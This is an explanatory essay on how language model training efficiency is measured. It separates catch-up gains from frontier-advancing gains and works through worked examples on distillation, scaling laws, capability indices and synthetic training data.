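# Catch-up and frontier-advancing efficiency gains in language model training

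## Training compute, capability and efficiency gains

Efficiency gains in language model training reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. They come from better model designs, training procedures and training data. Researchers usually call them "algorithmic progress", though an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, argues that the name is misleading because better data may account for most of the gain. The size of these gains affects how soon a smaller laboratory can match a larger one, and how much more the best models could improve if the supply of computing power stopped growing.

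### Counting training compute

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training runs text through the model, compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. This arithmetic is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run.

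For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²), or about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Some newer models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those N is the number used per token. The rule leaves out failed runs and the experiments before the final training run.

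Published figures for training compute may cover only pre-training, the long phase in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In post-training, which follows, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, owe much of that ability to post-training. Few developers publish how much compute post-training takes, and Epoch AI finds too little public data to estimate a reliable growth trend. For recent models, published figures may therefore leave out a good part of the total.

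### Loss and the scaling law

The natural measure of performance during pre-training is loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the text. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), while one that always gave it a probability of one in five would have a loss of 1.6.

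Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error from the limited amount of data. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to real training runs. If α were 0.3, a tenfold increase in parameters would halve A/N^α, and another tenfold increase would halve it again. Because each further step multiplies the compute required, charts of AI progress put compute on a logarithmic scale.

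A developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between a larger model and more text, since training compute (C) depends on the product of model size (N) and the amount of training text (D). Developers at first followed a scaling law that favoured large models trained on relatively little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found a better balance, with smaller models trained on more text. Ho and colleagues calculate that this change, which required no new architecture or chip, cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four for the largest models of the time.

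### Three measures of capability

Comparisons between finished models mostly rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, because a lower pre-training loss does not show whether a model can debug a program, and post-training can make a model far more useful without lowering that loss. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to full marks for the test to separate them. In its data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems on which GPT-5 later scored 87%. Measuring progress from the models of early 2023 to GPT-5 therefore requires both tests and a way to link their scores.

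The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one such way. As Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it, the index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale by using the models that took several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability c, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s. The expected score is

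score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope governs how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty: between ECI 140 and ECI 150 the expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one.

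Epoch AI fixes the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which puts Llama 2 70B at about 117 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at about 126. Differences between scores can be compared across years, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as large as one from 140 to 150. Ratios between scores are not meaningful because the zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI warns that past values may shift a little whenever it refits the index with new results. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not compute or release dates, so anyone plotting ECI against compute can examine a relationship that is not already built into the numbers.

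ECI has weaknesses that matter for comparing leaders with followers. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) do this more aggressively. If so, ECI understates the gap between leaders and followers. The size of the gap can also depend on whether it is measured with one benchmark or the whole index. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, scored 91% on GSM8K, about the same as GPT-4, but its ECI is about 120, six points below GPT-4's. It is a coding model, and a general index can undervalue specialists, so the true gap is debatable. A single number also hides differences among the leading models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but behind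 it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests AI models, is a weighted average. Version 5.0.1 groups nine evaluations into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth a quarter of the total, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model's score depends heavily on these weights. Raschka's public gallery of model profiles lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on version 5.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. If knowledge work counted for 40% and the other categories for 20% each, the same results would give about 29.

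The Artificial Analysis index is useful for ranking models scored on the same version, but it is a poor measure of progress over years. The index dates from January 2024, but all nine of its current evaluations were added in January 2026 or later. Artificial Analysis changes the tests to reduce saturation, make gaming harder and get closer to real work. As a result, a score of 40 in 2024 and a score of 40 in late 2026 represent quite different abilities. Measuring how much cheaper it has become to reach a score of 40 therefore requires results for both the older and newer models on the same version.

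METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times professionals on its tasks, runs each model on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

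Because the tasks range from seconds to many hours, the horizon can measure both GPT-2 and the models of 2025 on one scale, and the 2025 paper found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This growth rate is much more certain than the horizon of any single model. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The note also reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, so the trend does not describe general capability.

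Horizon estimates are most reliable for the years from 2019 to about the start of 2026, and newer values need more care. When METR (2026) revised the task suite that same month, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated 14 models. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to the fit that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. This changes the slope slightly as well as the level. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with this suite. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

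### Efficiency gains and effective compute

With methods held fixed, more training compute gives more capability. This relationship appears as a rising curve on a chart with capability on the vertical axis and the logarithm of training compute on the horizontal axis. A better method shifts the curve to the left because the same capability takes less compute. The efficiency gain, g, is the factor by which the required compute falls.

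Suppose a new method has g = 3. A developer who wanted only to match Llama 2 70B could do it with 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 8.4 × 10²³. A developer who spent the full 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP would get a better model, one that would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old method. Effective compute expresses this as a single quantity:

effective compute = g × training compute

with g counted from some reference year. Ho and colleagues build the same idea into the scaling law by letting each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass. Effective compute then grows through both channels, and its doubling time T_C follows from the doubling times for parameters and data: 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. If effective parameters doubled every 30 months and effective data every 20, effective compute would double every 12.

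The definition assumes that the curve moves left by the same distance everywhere. Some improvements help large training runs more than small ones, so a value of g for them means little without the amount of compute at which it was measured. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger or larger one, causes a deeper problem. Epoch AI gives the example of a world where the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation can reproduce that model's capability with less compute, but it does not let a developer use another 10²⁵ FLOP to train a better model. The developer would still be counted as having more effective compute.

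### Converting between rates

Sources give efficiency gains as a yearly factor, in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or as a halving time. A gain of 3× a year means that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls to a third each year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so r× a year equals log₁₀ r OOM a year. The halving time is the time the required compute takes to fall by half, which is 12 × log 2 / log r months. A gain of 3× a year is therefore 0.48 OOM a year, or a halving time of 7.6 months.

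| Fall in required compute per year | OOM per year | Halving time | Total fall after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 0.15 | 24 months | 2.8× |
| 2× | 0.30 | 12 months | 8× |
| 2.8× | 0.45 | 8 months | 23× |
| 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 27× |
| 3.2× | 0.50 | 7.2 months | 32× |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 1,000× |

The row with a 24-month halving time matches the pace of Moore's law for computing hardware, which Epoch AI uses as a comparison, and the 8-month row matches Ho and colleagues' central estimate for pre-training. Differences in the yearly rate compound quickly. The capability that required 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP in July 2023 would require about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP three years later if the requirement fell 3× a year, and 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it fell 10× a year.

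Growth rates expressed in orders of magnitude (OOM) can be added. If the compute used in the largest training run grew by 4× a year (0.60 OOM) and efficiency by 3× (0.48 OOM), effective compute would grow by 1.08 OOM a year, or 12×. If the largest run then stopped growing, effective compute would still grow by 0.48 OOM a year, provided that the full 3× efficiency gain was available to the most capable models and not just to developers catching up with them.

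The training compute needed to reach an existing level of capability can fall without the best models improving any faster. The question is how much of this yearly fall also helps advance the most capable models.

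## Matching an old capability for less, and reaching further on the same compute

People use "algorithmic progress" for two different changes. A catch-up gain reduces the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. A frontier-advancing gain lets the most capable models become more capable on the same compute. Catch-up is much easier to measure, because measuring it requires only release dates, capability scores and estimates of training compute.

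### Two definitions

Let C_min(K, t) be the least training compute a developer needs to reach capability K at date t, given the methods, data and other models available then. Let K_max(C, t) be the highest capability a developer can reach at date t with training compute C. On any date, the two functions describe the same curve, read from different axes. For example, if a developer needs at least 10²⁴ FLOP to reach level 24, then level 24 is the highest a developer can reach with 10²⁴ FLOP.

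The difference appears when one asks how fast the curve moves. The catch-up factor compares the cost of one fixed level at the start and end of a year:

catch-up factor = C_min(K, t) / C_min(K, t+1)

The frontier factor starts from a fixed budget C, usually that of the largest training run. Call the level that this budget reaches a year later K′, so that K′ = K_max(C, t+1). The frontier factor is the number of times C that the old methods would have needed to get there:

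frontier factor = C_min(K′, t) / C

If the compute needed to reach every capability level falls by the same factor g over a year, a budget of C achieves what gC achieved a year earlier, or K_max(C, t+1) = K_max(gC, t). The catch-up and frontier factors then both equal g. The usual definition of effective compute assumes this even shift, which lets one number describe both gains. But the two factors can differ, because the catch-up factor applies to a level that somebody has already reached and the frontier factor to one that nobody had reached at the start of the year, and the compute needed can fall by a larger factor at one level than at the other.

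### A 30× fall that moves the frontier by 3×

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Each extra level of capability takes ten times the compute, and a leader sets the record by reaching level 25 with 10²⁵ FLOP. Over the next year, general improvements cut the compute needed for every level by 3×. Followers can also distil the leader's model (the teacher) into their own (the student). This cuts the compute they need for levels up to 25 by a further 10×, but it cannot make the student more capable than the teacher.

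Reaching level 25 now takes 10²⁵ / 30, or 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A leader who uses 10²⁵ FLOP again has no better model to learn from and benefits only from the general improvements. The leader's new model matches one that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year earlier, which puts it at level 25.48. If the full 30× gain had applied to the leader, the same compute would have reached level 26.48.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Level at the start | Level a year later | Level if 30× applied everywhere |
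|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 22.00 | 23.48 | 23.48 |
| 3.3 × 10²³ | 23.52 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| 10²⁴ | 24.00 | 25.00 | 25.48 |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 24.52 | 25.00 | 26.00 |
| 10²⁵ | 25.00 | 25.48 | 26.48 |

Extra compute between 3.3 × 10²³ and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't improve capability. A student model already matches its teacher at the lower figure, and a developer without a teacher needs the higher figure to reach the same capability. This assumes that students can't surpass their teachers, which is a simplification. If they could do so slightly, capability would rise slowly over this range.

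The measured catch-up rate also depends on the period it covers. If general improvements continue at 3× in the second year, the compute needed to reach level 25 falls only 3× that year, because followers already got the saving from distillation in the first. The total fall over two years is 90×, or about 9.5× a year, compared with 30× in the first year alone.

### Other reasons the two rates differ

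Methods that need a teacher model speed up catch-up more than progress at the frontier, while methods that save more compute in larger training runs do the opposite. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and other newer methods with an older design, the LSTM. It finds that the newer methods together save about 8× in compute for models at the level of a transformer trained on 10¹⁵ FLOP, and perhaps 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP. A saving measured on small models would then understate the saving in the largest runs.

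Diminishing returns can slow the frontier while leaving both factors equal. If each level above 25 took a hundred times the compute of the one before, a 3× gain would add 0.24 of a level at the top instead of 0.48, but followers would still reach level 25 with a third of the compute. Catch-up measured as a factor and frontier progress measured in index points would therefore diverge, even though the curve has moved left by the same distance everywhere.

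The developer that first reached a capability level may also have used more compute than necessary. C_min is the least compute a developer could have used, but the historical record shows only how much developers did use. If the leader used 10²⁵ FLOP where 2 × 10²⁴ would have been enough, a competent follower appears to deliver a 5× gain without any new method. The leader can also gain from correcting its own mistake, but only once.

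These effects overlap in real data, and the resulting numbers can differ greatly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000× over its sample period, while improvements shared by all developers came to only 7.5×. The larger figure also includes individual developers' own techniques and the peculiarities of single models.

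### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, name two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance. They measure investment in dollars rather than FLOP, so cheaper chips contribute to both effects. In one of their examples, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

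Their basic model uses a single curve for everyone. A large investor reaches a new capability first, a mid-sized company reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the large investor has moved further ahead, because each efficiency gain that helped the others also raised the performance it could reach. Capabilities can therefore spread widely without the large investor losing its advantage.

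This conclusion assumes that investments stay constant, that every developer has the same improvements, and that developers can use only the capabilities of models they train themselves. Distillation violates the third assumption because a follower's model learns from one that the follower did not pay to train. Secrecy violates the second and favours the leader, since a method the leader keeps to itself advances the frontier but doesn't help followers until it leaks or someone rediscovers it. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions later in the paper, where they discuss secrecy, paid access to models and the public release of model parameters.

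They also consider fields where performance has a ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more efficient training has done little for the leading developers since. The access effect continues in such a field, so followers close the gap. For general-purpose language models, ceilings matter mainly when a benchmark saturates.

### Effective compute and the run nobody made

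Nobody can look up one term in the frontier factor, C_min(K′, t), which is the compute needed to reach a new level with the methods that existed before anyone had reached it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) ran into this problem in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* when they tried to estimate effective compute.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) mainly measured catch-up gains. They found that the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the wave of interest in neural networks, fell 44× by 2019, halving about every 16 months. They also estimated the growth in effective compute from 2012 to 2018. Over those years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000×, while the compute needed for AlexNet-level accuracy fell 25×. They multiplied the two figures to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective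 compute.

To explain what that product means, they defined effective compute by comparing the compute used to train the leading models of 2018 with the compute it would have taken to scale up 2012 models until they were equally capable. Scaling up could include more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They had first thought of asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the answer. Giving the problem to talented physicists and mathematicians who knew nothing of modern machine learning could approximate it, but they judged that this would be very expensive.

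The version they chose is no easier to observe, because nobody in 2012 had the compute for such a run. It would have set the record, and later models that matched it with less compute would count as catch-up. Repeating the exercise today means training an obsolete design with a multiple of the compute used for a leading model. Researchers can instead train old designs at several small sizes, fit a scaling law and extrapolate, as Hernandez and Brown suggested. That estimate is accurate only if the old design would have kept improving as the scaling law predicts.

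They thought 25× was probably too low. AlexNet reached an accuracy no earlier system had reached, and the ideas behind it had already saved a great deal of compute before the measurement began. They also suggested that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to the level of AlphaGo, which beat top human players at Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. A catch-up measure starts when a level is first reached, so it misses these earlier savings. The argument is informal, but it shows that catch-up rates can be too low as well as too high when applied to the frontier.

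### Three similar figures for three different things

It is rarely clear which gain a published rate measures. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that three rates describe different things, although they seem to confirm one another. They are Epoch AI's halving time of 8 months, a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (a halving time of 6 months), and an estimate of 3× a year based on prices (about 7.6 months).

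Epoch AI's figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who used more than 200 evaluations of language models on two standard bodies of text, covering 2012 to 2023. Their 95% interval is about 5 to 14 months. They studied pre-training, so their estimate leaves out post-training improvements that help followers match a leader's benchmark scores. Byrnes also doubts that it measures a steady flow of new ideas. Suppose the transformer's efficiency advantage is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. Developers who trained ever larger transformers would then seem to have made 10× algorithmic progress, although nobody had improved the algorithm. Developers who can afford the larger runs do get that gain, but it stops growing once they stop scaling up.

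Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* guesses at the yearly efficiency gain in dollars. It starts from a rate of 1.68× a year, taken from a 2020 paper by a team Amodei led. This is probably the AlexNet result, since a 16-month halving time gives the same rate. Amodei thought that progress had since sped up and, after adding improvements in hardware and engineering, arrived at "maybe ~4x/year". The essay applies this rate to both kinds of gain. It says that a model 3 to 4 times cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then have been normal, and also that companies put the savings into smarter models. Using one rate for both assumes that the curve relating cost to capability shifts by the same factor along its whole length.

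Byrnes also suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, delays in moving data between them reduce their use from 60% of rated speed to 40%, and engineers then restore it to 60%. Someone might record the recovery as a 1.5× algorithmic gain, even though the company's growth in compute already counts the new chips at the usual rate of use. Byrnes adds that 4× a year would compound to an implausible total over seven years (about 16,000×), and estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 come to less than 10×, excluding the transformer and the better balance between model size and data. But Amodei offered 4× as the current rate, not a seven-year average, and Byrnes has no experience of training language models, so the estimate is less convincing than the warning about double counting.

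The price figure is for using models, not training them. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year. When they looked only at open models, to remove the effects of competition, and divided out the falling price of hardware, the decline was about 3× a year. Byrnes attributes most of this to distilling the best models into small, cheap ones, which is plausible, though untested in the essay. Over the same period, the price of running frontier models rose by 3× to 18× a year because the models were larger and did more reasoning.

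The choice of figure can change a policy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the 3× a year from Ho and colleagues to explain why inspectors would need to monitor more and more compute to detect training to a given capability. Detecting such training is a question about catch-up, and a country trying to evade inspection could use distillation and post-training as well as better pre-training. In the invented example, inspectors who wanted to catch every run capable of level 25 would have to lower their threshold after a year from 10²⁵ FLOP to 3.3 × 10²⁴ if only the general improvements were available, or to 3.3 × 10²³ if the leader's model was available as a teacher.

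Forecasts also depend on this choice. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating it without any growth in compute. One of the two conditions for this is that efficiency on tasks AI can already do grows faster than research staff has grown, which is about 2.4× a year. Tadepalli wants to measure how quickly running a model gets cheaper but has limited price data, so he pools four estimates. Converted to yearly factors, they are 3.2× from prices, 2.7× from pre-training, 2.5× from image recognition and 1.1× from the part of pre-training progress that does not depend on scale. The pooled rate of 2.5× barely meets the condition. The price estimate alone would meet it comfortably, while the 1.1× estimate would fall far short.

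### Gains that do not multiply

Compounding even a correct yearly rate can overstate the total gain, because the gains of different years may apply to different things. A farm that grows equal amounts of apples, oranges and pears might increase its apple harvest tenfold one year, its orange harvest tenfold the next and its pear harvest tenfold the year after. Multiplying the three gains gives 1,000×, but the farm produces only ten times as much fruit as it did at the start.

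Some improvements to language models help only at certain scales or for a limited time. A strict filter on web text may help a small model but be useless for a large one that needs all the text it can get. Training on one style of exam question raises scores on a benchmark that may no longer matter two years later. Other improvements, such as the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, still help in much larger runs, and later gains multiply with them. The share of the yearly rate that comes from lasting improvements has to be measured separately, because a single average combines both kinds.

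Distillation makes this error easy to make. Suppose the invented example runs for three years, with general improvements cutting the compute needed by 3× each year and distillation cutting it by a further 10×, once for each level, when a teacher exists. Every year, the previous record then takes 30× less compute to match. Multiplying these figures gives 27,000×, but the compute needed to reach level 25 has fallen 270×, and the leader's compute goes only 27× further than at the start.

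### When a distilled model sets the record

The definitions are harder to apply when the distilled model appears to be in the lead. Suppose that the public record is level 25, reached with 10²⁵ FLOP. A company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, reaches level 26 and does not release it. It then uses 10²⁴ FLOP to distill this model into a smaller one, which reaches level 25.5 and goes on sale. With the old methods, level 25.5 would have taken 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Outsiders see a new record on a tenth of the previous compute and infer that efficiency at the frontier has improved 32×.

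The small model did not advance the capability frontier, which is the highest level that any model has reached, released or not. The unreleased teacher had already reached 26 by spending more compute on old methods. The small model is a catch-up gain of 32×, made by the leading company itself. The public record rose because of a training run that outsiders could not see.

Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the question. The company already has the teacher, so it can train another student with only 10²⁴ FLOP. A rival without access to either model would still need 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An estimate of how far the company could go on a fixed supply of compute has to include the teacher's compute, because distillation from this teacher will not take the company past level 26.

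Outsiders often cannot tell which case they are looking at. Amodei denied rumours that a larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was ahead of its rivals on many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out distilled models when it relates capability to training compute, because the teacher's compute could distort the relationship. But developers do not always disclose distillation, so some distilled models may remain in the data.

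Counting only part of the training compute can produce enormous efficiency ratios. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 86% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, just above the 85.7% of a model with 235 billion, and that the larger model took nearly 60,000 times more training compute. The difference in parameters explains a factor of 29 at most. Under the 6ND rule, the small model would also have to have been trained on about 2,000 times less text. The comparison therefore probably counts only the final distillation step and omits the small model's pre-training and all the compute used for its teacher. A follower who can download a pre-trained small model and get the teacher's outputs at low cost does pay for little more than that last step.

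## How followers match a leader with less compute

A follower can train on a leader's outputs, use better text, or adopt methods that the leader has already tested. Training on another model's outputs usually limits the follower to roughly that model's level. Better text and methods don't have this limit, and the leader can often use them too.

### Training on a teacher's probabilities

Ordinary training gives a model one correct next token at each position, while distillation in its original form gives the student model the teacher model's probability for every possible token. After "she poured the tea into the", a teacher might assign a probability of 70% to "cup", 20% to "mug" and 10% to "sink". A web page contains only one of these continuations, so a model learning from web pages needs many similar sentences to work out how likely the others are.

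In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues write the loss at one position as

L_KD = −τ² Σₐ pₐ log qₐ

Here pₐ is the teacher's probability for token a, qₐ is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The temperature, τ, flattens both distributions when it is above 1, which gives unlikely tokens more weight. At τ = 2, the teacher's 70%, 20% and 10% become about 52%, 28% and 20%. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with its knowledge. Developers can mix in the ordinary next-token loss, L_NTP:

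L = (1 − λ) L_NTP + λ L_KD

Busbridge and colleagues used pure distillation (λ = 1) with τ = 1. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens.

This method needs the teacher's parameters or its full probabilities. Companies that sell access to closed models generally return only text, or probabilities for a few likely tokens. A developer can therefore use the method on its own models and on open-weight ones, but rarely on a rival's closed model.

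Busbridge and colleagues found that in some runs the student ended with a slightly lower loss on real text than its teacher. They also found that a better teacher is harder for a student of fixed size to imitate, and that past some point improving the teacher makes the student worse. This problem is known as the capacity gap.

The classic example of distillation is DistilBERT, a 2019 model trained to imitate Google's BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capability with 40% fewer parameters and took about 3% of the training compute, a thirty- to forty-fold saving. That figure overstates the saving because it leaves out the compute used to train BERT and compares DistilBERT with a slightly better model. Ordinary training to 97% of BERT's capability would have taken less compute than training BERT did.

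### Training on written answers and reasoning

Most of what people now call distillation uses only the text that a stronger "teacher" model produces. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes it as a kind of synthetic data, in which a developer collects the teacher's outputs, usually through a paid interface, and trains its own model to predict them. The training uses the ordinary next-token loss, applied to the teacher's answers instead of web pages. The follower needs access to the teacher and a good set of prompts.

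Each position now carries less information, because the student sees one token instead of a probability distribution. But a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, includes steps that a question and its solution leave out.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed the value of such traces in its 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model. It used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on them, without reinforcement learning. A fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model of the same size, that model solved 47.0%.

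The saving here was in post-training. The student started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which was pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1's base model. If the 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student was trained on them twice, the fine-tuning took about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the student's total.

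In a newer variant, the student attempts the problem first and the teacher grades each token, so training corrects mistakes the student actually makes. In Alibaba's tests on its Qwen3 models, this raised the AIME 2024 score to 74.4%, from 55.0% with copied answers alone, using about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning needed. The usual form requires the teacher's probabilities, but Microsoft researchers have developed a version that works from text. They train a second model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's and use its output as the training signal.

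A student can become more reliable than its teacher by training only on the teacher's correct attempts. Suppose a teacher solves a certain type of problem 40% of the time. If a developer collects eight independent attempts at each problem, at least one will be correct about 98% of the time. The developer needs a way to check answers, which is easy for arithmetic and for code with tests, but hard for essays. The developer can also continue with reinforcement learning after distillation. The teacher then gives the student a better starting point, but the student's later progress takes additional compute.

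### Counting the teacher's compute

How much distillation saves depends on who paid for the teacher. Take an invented teacher that cost 10²⁵ FLOP to train and students that cost 3 × 10²³ FLOP each. Assume that the students match the teacher and that each would have needed 10²⁵ FLOP without it. If n students share the cost of the teacher, the saving per student is

saving = 10²⁵ / (10²⁵/n + 3 × 10²³)

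| Students | Compute per student (FLOP) | Saving per student |
|---|---|---|
| 1, teacher counted | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | none |
| 10, teacher counted | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.7× |
| 100, teacher counted | 4 × 10²³ | 25× |
| Any number, teacher ignored | 3 × 10²³ | 33× |

A developer that trains a teacher and only one student uses 3% more compute than ordinary training would have taken. The saving approaches 33× only when many students share the teacher. A follower who gets the teacher's outputs cheaply gets the full 33× saving with its first student, because someone else trained the teacher.

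Running the teacher also takes compute. Busbridge and colleagues include this in their accounting. With the usual approximations, which they refine for small models, the total is

C ≈ 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The three terms are the cost of training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher. If the invented teacher has five times as many parameters as the student and has to process all the student's text, running it adds 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The student then costs 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the saving falls from 33× to 12.5× even with the teacher's training left out. Storing the teacher's outputs and reusing them for later students spreads this cost. Fine-tuning on a modest number of written answers largely avoids it.

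According to the scaling law that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their experiments, distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the compute or text available for the student is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gives the student a lower loss for the same total compute. With plenty of text and compute, ordinary training catches up with distillation even when the teacher already exists, because the student's size then limits its performance and an imperfect teacher can limit it further.

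These results cover pre-training loss on one collection of English web text. They do not measure how much compute a student needs to learn a reasoning skill in post-training, where results from the R1 students suggest that having a teacher saves a lot of compute. The argument about the teacher's own compute applies there too.

### Better data

Developers can train a model on a teacher's answers to particular prompts, but they can also ask a model to write textbooks, exercises or clearer versions of web pages, and then pre-train another model on the result. Microsoft's Phi models made this approach well known. Phi-1, a coding model from 2023 with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 7 billion tokens of filtered code and of textbook material and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It repeated this text several times, for a total of about 50 billion tokens. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set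 of short programming problems. StarCoder, an open model from the same year with 15.5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens and solved 33.6%. By the 6ND rule, StarCoder used more than 200 times as much training compute as Phi-1.

The comparison leaves out GPT-3.5's training. It also favours Phi-1 because Phi-1's exercises had the same format as HumanEval, with short functions to complete, while StarCoder learned from ordinary code in many languages. Later Phi models give better evidence that a student model can outperform its teacher. Microsoft reported that Phi-4, which learned largely from synthetic data, scored 56.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, against 50.6% for its main teacher, GPT-4o. GPT-4o remained better at other kinds of question, such as recalling facts.

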